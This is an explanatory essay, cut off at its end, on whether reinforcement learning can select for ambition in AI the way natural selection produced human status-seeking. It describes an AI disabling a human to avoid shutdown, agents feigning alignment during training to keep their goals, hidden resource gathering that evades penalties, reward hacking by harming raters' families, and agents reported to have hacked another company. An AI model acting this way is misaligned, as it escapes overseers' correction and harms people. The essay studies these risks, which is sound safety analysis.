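# Whether outcome-based AI training recreates the selection pressures that produced human ambition

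## Human ambition, natural selection and AI training

Most people want some mixture of wealth, standing and influence, and many go on wanting more after they have enough to live on. Evolutionary biologists explain this partly by natural selection. Ancestors who gained status tended to have more children, who inherited some of the traits that had led their parents to pursue it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no ancestors in that sense, but developers train it by a process that also favours some behaviour over others. In reinforcement learning, the method behind today's AI agents, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks are long, and money, computing power or influence over people may help a model complete them. Researchers disagree about whether such training could give a model something like human ambition.

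The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI would have no drive to dominate. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, they wrote that intelligence is an ability to gain and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and that it does not supply the goal. People confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because, among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped an animal to dominate others and so to reproduce. Natural selection gave even the simplest organisms a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so on this view they have neither that instinct nor an urge to dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. In July 2026 agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather'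 Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*; he blames badly designed containment and says the agents were doing what people had asked of them.

Evan Hubinger works at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he rates current models as mostly well aligned. But he predicts that enough reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods will select for agents that seek resources and power. He adds that developers had done little training of this kind, so his forecast had little direct evidence behind it at the time.

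Zador and LeCun conclude from animal examples that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and competing males sometimes fight for access to females. These examples fit at least as well with the explanation that the drive to dominate appears in the sex that gains matings by it. If that explanation is right, AI's lack of evolutionary ancestry does not by itself protect people from AI that seeks dominance, and a great deal depends on whether training rewards anything comparable.

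### Behaviour, plan and drive

Ambition is a lasting, open-ended motive to gain resources, status or influence beyond what the current task needs. People arguing about AI often confuse this motive with things that only look like it.

Acquisitive behaviour is the easiest to observe. It means gaining resources or influence in a particular situation, whatever the motive. A coding agent that rents a second server to finish on time has behaved acquisitively, and its log will contain the rental but may not contain the reason. To classify such acts, researchers have to attribute a purpose to the agent. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, counts an attack as power-seeking if the attacker already has secure resources, and as self-preservation if it needs the resources to survive.

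An agent may also plan to gain power as an instrumental goal, because power would help it achieve something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a minimal example in the public exchange that followed the 2019 article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and 0 otherwise, and a nearby human has probability p of switching it off first. If the robot does nothing about this, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it has a button that disables the human, pressing the button raises its expected reward to 1, so the best policy is to press it however small p is, even though nobody has built in a survival instinct or a desire for power.

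Zador objected that people would retaliate. If retaliation would stop the delivery with probability q, pressing the button improves the robot's chance of delivering the coffee only when q is smaller than p. LeCun added that designers would put safeguards into the objective, and that the robot's interest in its own survival disappears once the coffee has arrived. Russell's arithmetic is correct for the case he defined, and it shows that an agent can act dangerously without a drive to dominate, but not how often real agents will face such incentives.

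According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), a plan of this kind requires that the agent's behaviour come from planning, that the agent care about outcomes far enough ahead to get power and then use it, and that the attempt look better, all things considered, than carrying on as normal. An agent with ten minutes left on a coding task, for example, may not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. (Carlsmith uses "ambition" more narrowly, for how much an AI values what a successful grab for power would bring.) On the last condition, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an argument for catastrophe must show that agents would accept the harm involved in taking power, as well as that they would find power useful.

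A drive is different again, because the agent wants its object for its own sake, as a terminal goal. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has publicly expressed both ideas. He summed up one test of a chatbot by saying "They want to survive like we do", which suggests a drive. But when questioned for Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), he gave an instrumental argument: an agent that can form subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. An instrumental interest in survival should end when the task is over, whereas a drive should persist.

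An instrumental plan counts as ambition only if the goal behind it is lasting and open-ended. A robot told to fetch one coffee has no reason to seek a larger share of the coffee market, but an agent told to make a company grow for as long as possible might have reason to seek market share.

### How natural selection produces a drive

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, sets out the three conditions to which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection in 1970. Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation), those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference (heredity). Fitness here means an individual's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Natural selection occurs when all three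 conditions hold, and only then. Because the conditions don't require genes or even living things, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks could apply them to competing AI systems.

Small advantages have large effects under these conditions. Suppose that one person in a hundred has a stronger taste for status, that these people raise 2.2 surviving children while others raise 2.0, and that children copy the taste exactly. The ratio of people with the taste to people without it then grows by a tenth each generation. After about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years, half the population has it. Real inheritance is much less exact and real advantages come and go, so the figure only roughly illustrates how a modest edge compounds.

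Biologists call the effect that made a trait spread in this way its function. A creature with the trait need not want that effect. A desire for status may have spread because it led to more surviving children, but a hunter with that desire wants the respect of other hunters and may not think about children at all. Similarly, people who use contraception still want sex. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* points out that contraception weakens the link between sexual behaviour and reproductive success in industrialized populations.

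### What status paid in children

In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, the anthropologists von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) pooled 288 statistical associations from 46 earlier studies to test whether men with higher status had greater reproductive success. They chose nonindustrial societies to limit the effects of contraception, modern medicine and a preference for small families. They measured status by physical strength and size, hunting skill, material wealth and political influence. They measured reproductive success by the number of children born, the number who survived, child deaths, success in finding mates, and qualities of the wife such as her age and productivity.

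The overall correlation between men's status and reproductive success was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31), on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. This means that status accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in reproductive success. For males of other primate species, the corresponding figure was 0.80 on a transformed scale (Fisher's Z), equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The primate figure relates rank to mating success alone, which exaggerates the contrast a little. Still, high rank benefits male monkeys and apes far more than it benefits men.

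The foraging societies matter most here, since people lived by foraging for most of human history and many foraging bands are egalitarian. If status had begun to improve reproductive success only when farming and herding created large fortunes, selection would have had far less time to work. But the association between status and reproductive success was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who tend gardens with simple tools and 0.18 among farmers. It was 0.29 among herders, based on only 15 results, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Marriage made more difference than livelihood, as the effect of status on the number of surviving children was roughly a third smaller in monogamous societies.

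These are correlations, and they cover men only. Living foragers may also differ from ancestral ones, as von Rueden and Jaeggi acknowledge. A larger gap is that the study measured differential fitness, which is only one of Lewontin's conditions, and did not test whether a desire for status passes from parent to child. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also observe that sexual reproduction breaks up the gene combinations of successful men, so those men's descendants need not prosper generation after generation. The two researchers call the result "consistent with an evolved basis for status pursuit", which seems about right. The average also doesn't show whether men benefit from climbing without limit or just from staying off the bottom, and only the first would favour open-ended ambition.

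Men could also gain status and reproduce successfully by being useful to other people, not only by pushing them around. Anthropologists distinguish dominance, deference gained by force or threat, from prestige, deference freely given to the skilled or admired. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among the Tsimane of Amazonian Bolivia, dominant and prestigious men both have more children within marriage for their age and more affairs outside it, but only prestige is associated with fewer child deaths. Prestigious men, unlike dominant ones, also marry women who start having children younger, which seems to be the strongest link between status and fitness there.

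A man who sought status by bullying others could do badly, because people often band together against those who rule by force. In many nomadic foraging groups, the adult men decide by consensus and leaders gain little or nothing materially. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that such coalitions may help explain why status benefits humans less than it benefits other primates. Altruism can also spread where it helps relatives or is returned. Humans therefore inherited a readiness to cooperate and a dislike of being dominated along with the wish to rise, and an evolutionary account that includes only the wish to rise leaves out much of what selection did.

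People in industrial societies still want money and rank, although the reproductive advantage of having them has shrunk. Several studies that von Rueden and Jaeggi cite find only a modest link between men's wealth and their number of children, and it exists largely because poorer men are more often childless. The link can even reverse where children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth, because parents who invest in status then have reason to have fewer children.

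### One coding task, from prompt to weight update

AI training starts differently from natural selection, with a language model learning to predict large amounts of mostly human writing. The model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. This first stage is called pretraining, and the later stages, called post-training, turn the predictor into an assistant or an agent. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio describes three kinds of reinforcement learning used in post-training. The model practises reasoning on problems with checkable answers, learns to complete tasks with software tools, or earns reward for behaviour that human raters, or AI systems that predict their judgments, approve of. Reinforcement learning is outcome-based when the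 score depends on how an attempt turned out.

For example, an agent might be asked to repair a program that misreads dates. Working on a copy of the code, it opens files, tries a change, runs the program, tries another change and eventually declares itself finished. A script then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. An episode is one attempt, from its start until the reward arrives, and all the actions in it share that reward.

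The training software gives the model the same prompt eight times, say. Because the model chooses each step by a weighted lottery, the attempts come out differently. Suppose two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt stands 0.75 above the average and each failing one 0.25 below. The software now applies a policy gradient, one of a family of algorithms that shift a model's action probabilities in proportion to the reward that followed. ("Policy" means the model's rule for choosing actions.) In a simple version, each attempt changes the weights θ by

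Δθ = η × (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the attempt's reward, b is the average over the eight attempts, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely, Σ adds up these directions over all the actions in the attempt, and η is a small step size. Above-average attempts push their own actions up and below-average attempts push theirs down.

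At one point in the task, the model had a 30% chance of reading the error log before editing and a 70% chance of editing straight away. One of the passing attempts read the log first. With a step size of 0.1 and one adjustable value for each option, that attempt alone would raise the 30% to about 32%. A real model uses the same weights in many other situations, so the update also changes its behaviour on tasks unrelated to dates.

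The formula has no term for which steps helped. If a passing attempt also tidied up an irrelevant comment, tidying comments becomes slightly more likely too. Over thousands of episodes, an irrelevant habit should turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in its likelihood roughly cancel. Training also has a horizon, which is how far into the future an action's consequences can affect its reward. Here the horizon ends with the tests. If the repaired program crashes a month later, the reward stays at 1. A spare server that the agent secured for future use adds nothing to the reward unless it helps before the tests run.

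Lewontin's conditions have rough counterparts in AI training. The attempts vary, their rewards differ, and the new weights carry the better-scoring behaviour into the next round. Training repeatedly revises one network, though, rather than producing offspring from parents, and people write the tests. Zador and LeCun are right that AI systems did not go through biological natural selection, but a different kind of selection has shaped some of these systems' behaviour. The fitness of a pattern in an AI model is the extent to which its behaviour causes training and release to keep it. In both biology and training, selection pressure is how much a trait raises its own chance of persisting or spreading.

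Rewards stop when training ends, but the system, as Bengio puts it, "keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) raises the possibility that a model under constant pressure to produce what a grader scores highly might develop a general drive to do so, either instrumental or terminal. A model with either kind of drive, or with only a habit of fixing code, would pass the tests in the date-repair task and earn the same reward of 1, so the results could not show which of these training had produced.

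## When selection favours acquisition in evolution and in policy gradients

Whatever motive lies behind a behaviour, training makes the behaviour more common only if it tends to go along with higher reward. Natural selection follows a similar rule, and evolutionary biologists state it exactly in the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

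Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in one individual. For a taste for status, it could be 1 in people who have the taste and 0 in everyone else, so that the average, z̄, is the share of the population that has it. An individual's fitness, w, is measured here by surviving children, and w̄ is the population's average fitness. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness with the trait, is positive if people with the trait tend to have more children than others, negative if they tend to have fewer, and zero if the two are uncorrelated. In the rest of the formula, the transmission term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among that parent's children, and E averages over all parents.

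In the earlier example, the 1% of people with a taste for status raised an average of 2.2 children, while everyone else averaged 2.0. The covariance between having the taste and number of children is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.00198, and the average number of children across the population is 2.002. Dividing the covariance by this average gives about 0.001, so the share with the taste rises from 1% to 1.1% in one generation. The example assumed perfect inheritance, which makes the transmission term zero. If about one in eleven children of status-seekers failed to develop the taste, and no other children acquired it, the transmission term would cancel the gain.

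Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the Price equation by rearranging the definition of a change in an average. The equation therefore holds for any population, with or without genes, but it describes change without explaining its causes, such as why status-seekers had more children. Frank's larger claim is that natural selection and most learning algorithms, including those that train neural networks, share this mathematical structure.

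### From a population to a policy

A model in training is a single network, but its policy can be treated mathematically as a population. If the model gathers spare resources in 10% of its attempts, this corresponds to a population in which 10% of individuals do so. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence.

The simplest case is a model that chooses among a few ways of doing a task. A softmax policy keeps one adjustable number, x, for each option and converts these numbers into probabilities:

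p_i = exp(x_i) / Σ exp(x_j)

Let r_i be the average reward that option i earns, and r̄ the average over all the options, weighted by how often the model picks them. An ordinary policy gradient changes x_i at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄). The factor p_i is there because the model rarely tries a rare option and so learns about it slowly. A natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, rather than by how far the x's move. This correction cancels the factor, and each x_i then simply rises at the rate r_i. (Adding the same amount to every x leaves the probabilities alone, so only differences in reward matter.) As Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, point out, the probabilities then obey

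dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theorists use to describe how the shares of competing types change in a population. To see what happens to a behavioural trait, give each option a value z_i, such as 1 if it involves gathering resources and 0 if it does not. Multiplying both sides by z_i and adding up the options gives the change in the average:

dz̄/dt = Σ z_i p_i (r_i − r̄) = Cov(r, z)

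The result is the covariance term of the Price equation, with reward in place of fitness. The transmission term is zero because each option stays the same from one update to the next.

So acquisition spreads in evolution where it covaries with surviving offspring, and in training where it covaries with the score. Neither process favours it just because money, computing power or rank would be useful for many purposes.

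Real training is more complicated. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) draws the same link for policies that keep a separate number for each option, but a language model's options all share its weights. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that an idealized version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, takes the replicator form as its steps become very small. Shared weights reintroduce something like the transmission term, because an update on one task can change what the model does on another. Fitness can also depend on more than reward. Some training runs penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, so a well-rewarded behaviour spreads less than its reward alone would suggest.

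### An agent that gathers extra resources

An agent might at first gather extra resources, such as spare servers, in 10% of its episodes. If those episodes succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, and success earns a reward of 1, then the expected reward is 0.6 with gathering and 0.5 without it. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a step-by-step form of the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each option by exp(step size × expected reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a step size of 1, the odds of gathering grow by a factor of exp(0.6 − 0.5), or about 1.105, at each step. They start at 1 to 9, so the agent gathers in half its episodes after about 22 steps and in 90% of them after about 44.

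In the evolutionary case, the odds of having the taste for status grew by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so one policy-gradient step has about the same effect as one generation. The step size of 1 was chosen for convenience, and with steps a hundredth as large, the same change would take a hundred times as many.

If renting servers uses up time, gathering might cut the success rate to 45%. The log-odds of gathering then fall by 0.05 at each step, and after about 48 steps the agent gathers in only 1% of its episodes. Servers are still as useful in general, but the covariance between gathering and success is now negative, so training removes the habit.

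An ordinary policy gradient would also spread the habit when it raises reward, but more slowly. Starting from 10%, and with the same step size, gathering takes about 66 steps to reach 50% instead of 22. Starting from 1%, it takes about 540 instead of 46. A behaviour that a model almost never tries can therefore stay rare for a long time even if it earns more reward. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two options are equally good and better than some alternative, the ordinary gradient widens the lead of whichever was more common at the start. If a model began by preferring a modest method, an acquisitive method that works equally well would therefore lose ground to it.

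Chance also affects which behaviour training reinforces. In 1,000 episodes, about 100 of which involve gathering, the measured gap between the two success rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Training would usually detect the example's true gap of 10 points, but a gap of 1 point would be too small to distinguish from random variation. Biologists call the same problem genetic drift, in which chance outweighs a small advantage in a small population.

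Gathering resources may help on some training tasks and hurt on others. If it raised success by 10 points on a fifth of the tasks and lowered it by 5 points on the rest, the average effect would be a loss of 2 points. An agent that gathered at the same rate on every task would then be trained to gather less. An agent that could tell the tasks apart would learn to gather only where it helps. That agent would acquire resources in particular situations, but its training would not have favoured a wish for more than the task needs.

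### Behaviour that spreads by association

A trait can also spread without raising the score itself. In Frank's extension of the Price equation to several traits, the change in each trait depends on how strongly every trait affects fitness and on how the traits covary. If energetic people raised more children and also happened to care more about rank, and their children inherited both traits, a taste for rank would spread even if rank itself brought no extra children.

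Barzdukas and colleagues produced this kind of effect in language models. They trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning only on A questions, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from their labels. A larger model's accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on A questions and fell from 44% to zero on B questions.

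The name Alice and the refusal of B questions both became more common because they came with the correct answers, although neither was itself rewarded. In another version, the two characters had no names and reasoned in different languages. Reinforcement learning on the questions that the Chinese-reasoning character answered made the model more likely to reason in Chinese on both sets of questions, again without any reward for the language.

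The effects of reward on habits unrelated to success roughly cancel out over many episodes, but they may not for habits that a model already links to something useful. If a model's competence at running a business were linked to a tendency to seek expansion, rewarding the competence could strengthen that tendency too. The experiment shows that this is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often it happens, because the researchers created the links on purpose and do not expect them to closely resemble natural ones.

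### Where training and evolution part ways

Natural selection acts on whole organisms, while a policy gradient adjusts the individual weights of one network. A hunter who raises many children passes on helpful and harmful genes alike, but those genes carry nothing he learned about hunting. This difference matters for ambition because genes could not specify in advance which alliance a person should join or whose respect to win, and a general liking for respect was a workable substitute. Training can directly strengthen the habit of renting a second server when tests run slowly, without giving the model any liking for servers. Rewarding acquisition therefore need not lead to ambition, though it still could, because the weights that produce the renting also affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

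Developers also choose the tasks and the scoring, whereas nobody arranged for high rank to bring more children in foraging bands. They can limit the resources available or take points off for unnecessary acquisition. In the worked example, gathering raises expected reward by 0.1, so a penalty of 0.15 turns this into a loss of 0.05 and training removes the habit. But the penalty applies only when the scoring software detects the gathering. If it misses half the cases, the expected penalty is 0.075, which is too small to cancel the gain. Undetected gathering keeps the whole gain of 0.1, so training would favour hidden gathering over the open kind.

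Land or standing that a person acquires can help their children and grandchildren long after the person has died. In the coding task, by contrast, the training software gives each attempt a clean copy of the program and discards the copy afterwards. Later attempts inherit the updated weights, but not the servers, money or contacts that the agent acquired in earlier ones. Stockpiling resources for later attempts would therefore bring no reward, unless developers let files, accounts or memories carry over from one episode to the next.

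Finally, selection depends on how much one reproduces relative to rivals. The Price equation divides by average fitness, so if everyone has twice as many children, no trait becomes more common. Someone who prevents a rival from having children gains a larger share of the next generation without having more of their own. The policy gradient in the coding task is also relative, because it subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts. If all eight pass, none is reinforced. But each attempt works on its own copy of the program and cannot lower another's score, so sabotage brings no advantage. This difference disappears when agents are trained in competition with one another.

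### Pope's objection to the evolutionary comparison

Some researchers think that these differences make evolution useless as a guide to what AI systems will want. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution worked on two levels. It slowly changed the genes that build the brain, including the circuits that make certain experiences rewarding. Each brain then learned for a lifetime under the influence of those circuits, and what it had learned was lost at death, except for what culture had passed on. The brain's training objective does not include genetic fitness, and evolution doesn't correct a person who learns to want something that won't lead to descendants. On Pope's account, it is unsurprising that people don't pursue fitness.

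AI developers usually adjust the same network whose behaviour they are scoring. They could in principle search over millions of reward systems instead, training a new model under each and deleting it afterwards, but that would waste a great deal of computing power. Pope expects that training a model to act a certain way in one situation will mainly make it more likely to act similarly in similar situations.

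Pope also rejects the idea that contraception shows a trained system going wrong in a new environment. Each person is a new training run that learns from modern surroundings from birth, not a system trained on the savannah and then moved to the city. So how a human learns within one lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is, though Pope adds that being more informative than evolution is "such a stupidly low bar".

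The objection is strongest against the claim that a model will end up wanting things unrelated to its training because humans did, and much weaker against the worry that training will reward acquisition. If gradient descent, the general method of adjusting weights in small steps to improve a score, shapes behaviour as directly as Pope thinks, it will also directly shape acquisitive behaviour wherever that behaviour raises the score.

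Newer training methods may resemble evolution more closely. In the comments on Pope's essay, one reader asks whether reinforcement learning on very long chains of reasoning comes close to meeting the conditions for a human-like outcome. Another replies that training can adjust a model according to the content of its reasoning, while evolution cannot pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes, and that the model keeps its weights after each chain instead of starting again. The reply seems right, but outcome-based training uses only part of this advantage, because the update affects every step of the reasoning while the score depends only on how the attempt ended.

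### Mowshowitz and Byrnes

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects that Pope's conditions for trouble are too strict. Pope had written that repeating the human story would require developers to create an inner learner deliberately and give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process. Mowshowitz replies that intent makes no difference and that the inner learner need only be better than the outer process at the relevant things. He is also not reassured by the idea that each person is a fresh training run, because if motives depend on the details of a learner's data and conditions, developers who train each new model on new data with new techniques have reason to worry about what they will get.

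Pope replied in the comments that the strict conditions applied only to AI repeating the human story by the same mechanism, not to every way an AI's motives could go wrong. That settles part of the dispute, but he and Mowshowitz still disagree about whether the human outcome is evidence about AI. Mowshowitz argues that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, people would surely have found that encouraging about AI, so the actual outcome must be at least somewhat discouraging. Pope thinks that a two-level process would have produced humans who don't pursue fitness whether or not AI training is safe, so the fact that they don't is no evidence either way.

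Pope's reasoning holds if the two-level explanation is as certain as he believes, and Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Their disagreement matters less for ambition, because the covariance rule for a softmax policy follows from the training algorithm and would be true even if humans had never existed. Human evolution adds an actual case in which selection for one effect, surviving children, produced desires for other things, including status.

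Steven Byrnes accepts the comparison with learning in a human lifetime but is less reassured by it than Pope is. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts with little knowledge and adjusts through experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and reward signals. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says human rewards include relief from pain, food when hungry and various social drives. The learning process gradually "sculpts" a learner's motives until they predict the reward that a plan would bring.

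Byrnes warns that an AI's motives can come to fit its reward too well. An AI rewarded according to human feedback might discover that kidnapping the raters' families would secure good ratings. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. An AI could also come to seek power over people this way, without any counterpart to evolution.

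In Byrnes's picture, the scoring that developers write is the closest thing in AI training to the circuits that make admiration feel good. That gives developers more control over a model's motives than evolution gave anyone over human desires, at least during training. According to Mowshowitz, Byrnes also noted that the language models of 2023 could not learn autonomously as humans do, but that we should expect future ones to. If a model kept learning after release, the situations it met would also shape its motives, and its developers would no longer choose all of its tasks.

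### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala questions the usual starting point of the evolutionary comparison, which is that evolution optimized humans for fitness and failed to make them want it. A breeder who likes pale moths and lets mainly those reproduce is selecting for paleness. The genes for paleness then have high fitness, but this only measures how strongly the breeder favoured them, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds, rather than a breeder, decide which moths survive. *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading. Under each of the four definitions of fitness it examines, fitness can measure the intensity of selection, and biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

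Philosophers of biology have not settled this point. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler distinguishes definitions based on differences in fitness from those based on a trait's causal role. The causal-role definitions fit Sotala's argument better. They also naturally describe the Alice experiment, in which reinforcement learning selected for correct answers and the name came along with them.

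If Sotala is right, humans are not a clear case of selection failing to produce the motives it favoured. Selection favoured caring for children, wanting sex and seeking respect, and most people still do all three. Sotala takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained consistently towards good values would keep them. But the same reasoning applies to bad values, so a wish for more resources might last just as well if training consistently favoured it.

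Biologists calculate fitness after the fact, and early humans had no concept of it, so they could not have wanted to maximize it. Developers, by contrast, fix an AI's scoring rule before an attempt begins, and a model that has read about software testing can often guess the rule, so training could favour a desire for the score itself.

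## How the length of a task changes the payoff to resources and influence

Acquiring resources takes time that an agent could have spent on the task, so it raises the reward only if enough of the task remains afterwards. Suppose an agent produces one unit of output per step, and its reward is its total output when the episode ends. It can spend the first ten steps setting up an extra server, producing nothing, and then work 25% faster. In an episode of T steps, it produces T units without the server and 1.25 × (T − 10) with it, so the server increases output only if T is more than 50. In a 40-step episode, the server lowers output from 40 to 37.5. It raises output from 60 to 62.5 in a 60-step episode, and from 500 to 612.5 in a 500-step episode.

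When a task has no fixed end, researchers usually apply a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. One unit per step forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), and ten steps of setting up the server followed by 1.25 units per step forever are worth 1.25 × γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). Setting up the server gives a higher total if γ¹⁰ is more than 0.8, which requires γ to be above about 0.978. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about a tenth of an immediate one.

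Longer tasks also make it worth acquiring more. If the agent can keep adding servers, each of which takes ten steps to add and speeds up the work by a further 25%, another is worthwhile whenever more than 50 steps remain. In a 100-step episode, the agent does best by adding five servers and then working for the remaining 50 steps, which yields about 153 units. Adding seven servers yields 143, and adding servers until the end yields nothing. In a 500-step episode, the agent should spend 450 steps adding servers. These figures are far too generous because real returns diminish, but even with them, a deadline limits how many servers are worth adding. In an endless task with a discount factor γ above 0.978, another server is always worth adding, however many the agent already has.

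Natural selection has no deadline of this kind. A reputation gained at 20 can help a hunter for decades. The risk of death works much like a discount factor. If a person has a 2% chance of dying each year, a benefit t years away is worth 0.98ᵗ as much as the same benefit today. This yearly factor of 0.98 is just above the break-even value per step in the server example, and inheritance extends the horizon further. A lasting desire for status could therefore spread even if each gain in status took years to bring any benefit.

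### Hubinger's argument about long tasks

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger predicts that developers will train AIs on long tasks because an AI that could run a company, for example, would be very valuable. He argues that enough training on such tasks, which reward gaining resources and power, will probably produce coherent agents with long-term goals. Most such agents would try to keep their goals, so they would act as their developers wished during training in order to be released unchanged. Once a model does this, its score no longer depends on its real goals, so training puts no pressure on them and they could stay bad or get worse.

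In early 2024 Hubinger gave long-horizon training a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning accidentally selecting for a malicious character that the model had learned to imitate, and 5–10% to pretraining producing a misaligned model by itself, an estimate he has since cut to 1–5%. These are personal judgements, and he shows no calculation behind them. In November 2025 he still considered long-horizon training the most worrying of the three, though he thought the problem had hardly arisen yet. He thought the fairly small amounts of reinforcement learning done by then mostly drew out characters already present in the pretrained model. He saw Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a vending-machine business, as a sign of where training was heading.

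The argument is weakest in the step from planning to self-preservation. An agent trained to run a business for a simulated year has to plan over that year, and the server example shows why it might acquire substantial resources in the process. But it has a reason to protect its goals until release only if it cares about what happens after the episode, and long episodes do not directly reward caring about that.

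### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Hubinger's claim that long tasks reward power does not rely on human evolution. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that power helps with many objectives, not that AIs will seek power because humans do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite Zador and LeCun's article as an example of the opposing view, that people who worry about power-seeking are projecting human traits onto machines.

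Their agent lives in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states in which the effect of an action depends only on the current state. A reward function gives each state a reward. The power of a state, s, measures how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward that the best behaviour would earn from s onwards, and E averages over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

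In one example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two places where it can stay. The left-hand room has one, plus another that it can visit only every other step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For a very patient agent, the left-hand room has a power of about 0.58.

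Turner and colleagues prove that if one choice offers a copy of everything another offers, and perhaps more, it is the better choice for most reward functions, provided the agent cannot reach the same states by some third route. "Most" means that if you rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements will favour the choice with more options as will favour the other.

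An agent might instead care only about its average reward in the long run. In one example, such an agent could stay forever in any of four places, one of which is shutdown. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the four, swapping its reward with that of any other place makes shutdown no longer the best. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that at least three-quarters of the ways to arrange the rewards therefore count against shutdown. It also suggests that, in a game as rich as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

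In these results too, keeping options open is valuable only to an agent that looks beyond the next state. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state, so if rewards are random and independent, the left-hand and right-hand rooms are equally likely to be the better choice, whatever lies inside them.

The theorems cover agents that behave optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe, but real models make mistakes and see only part of their surroundings. Having many options also differs from controlling other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

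### From optimal agents to trained ones

A trained model might not pursue the reward it received in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that the model learns some goal, and considers every goal that would have produced the same behaviour during training. For example, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fitted its training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

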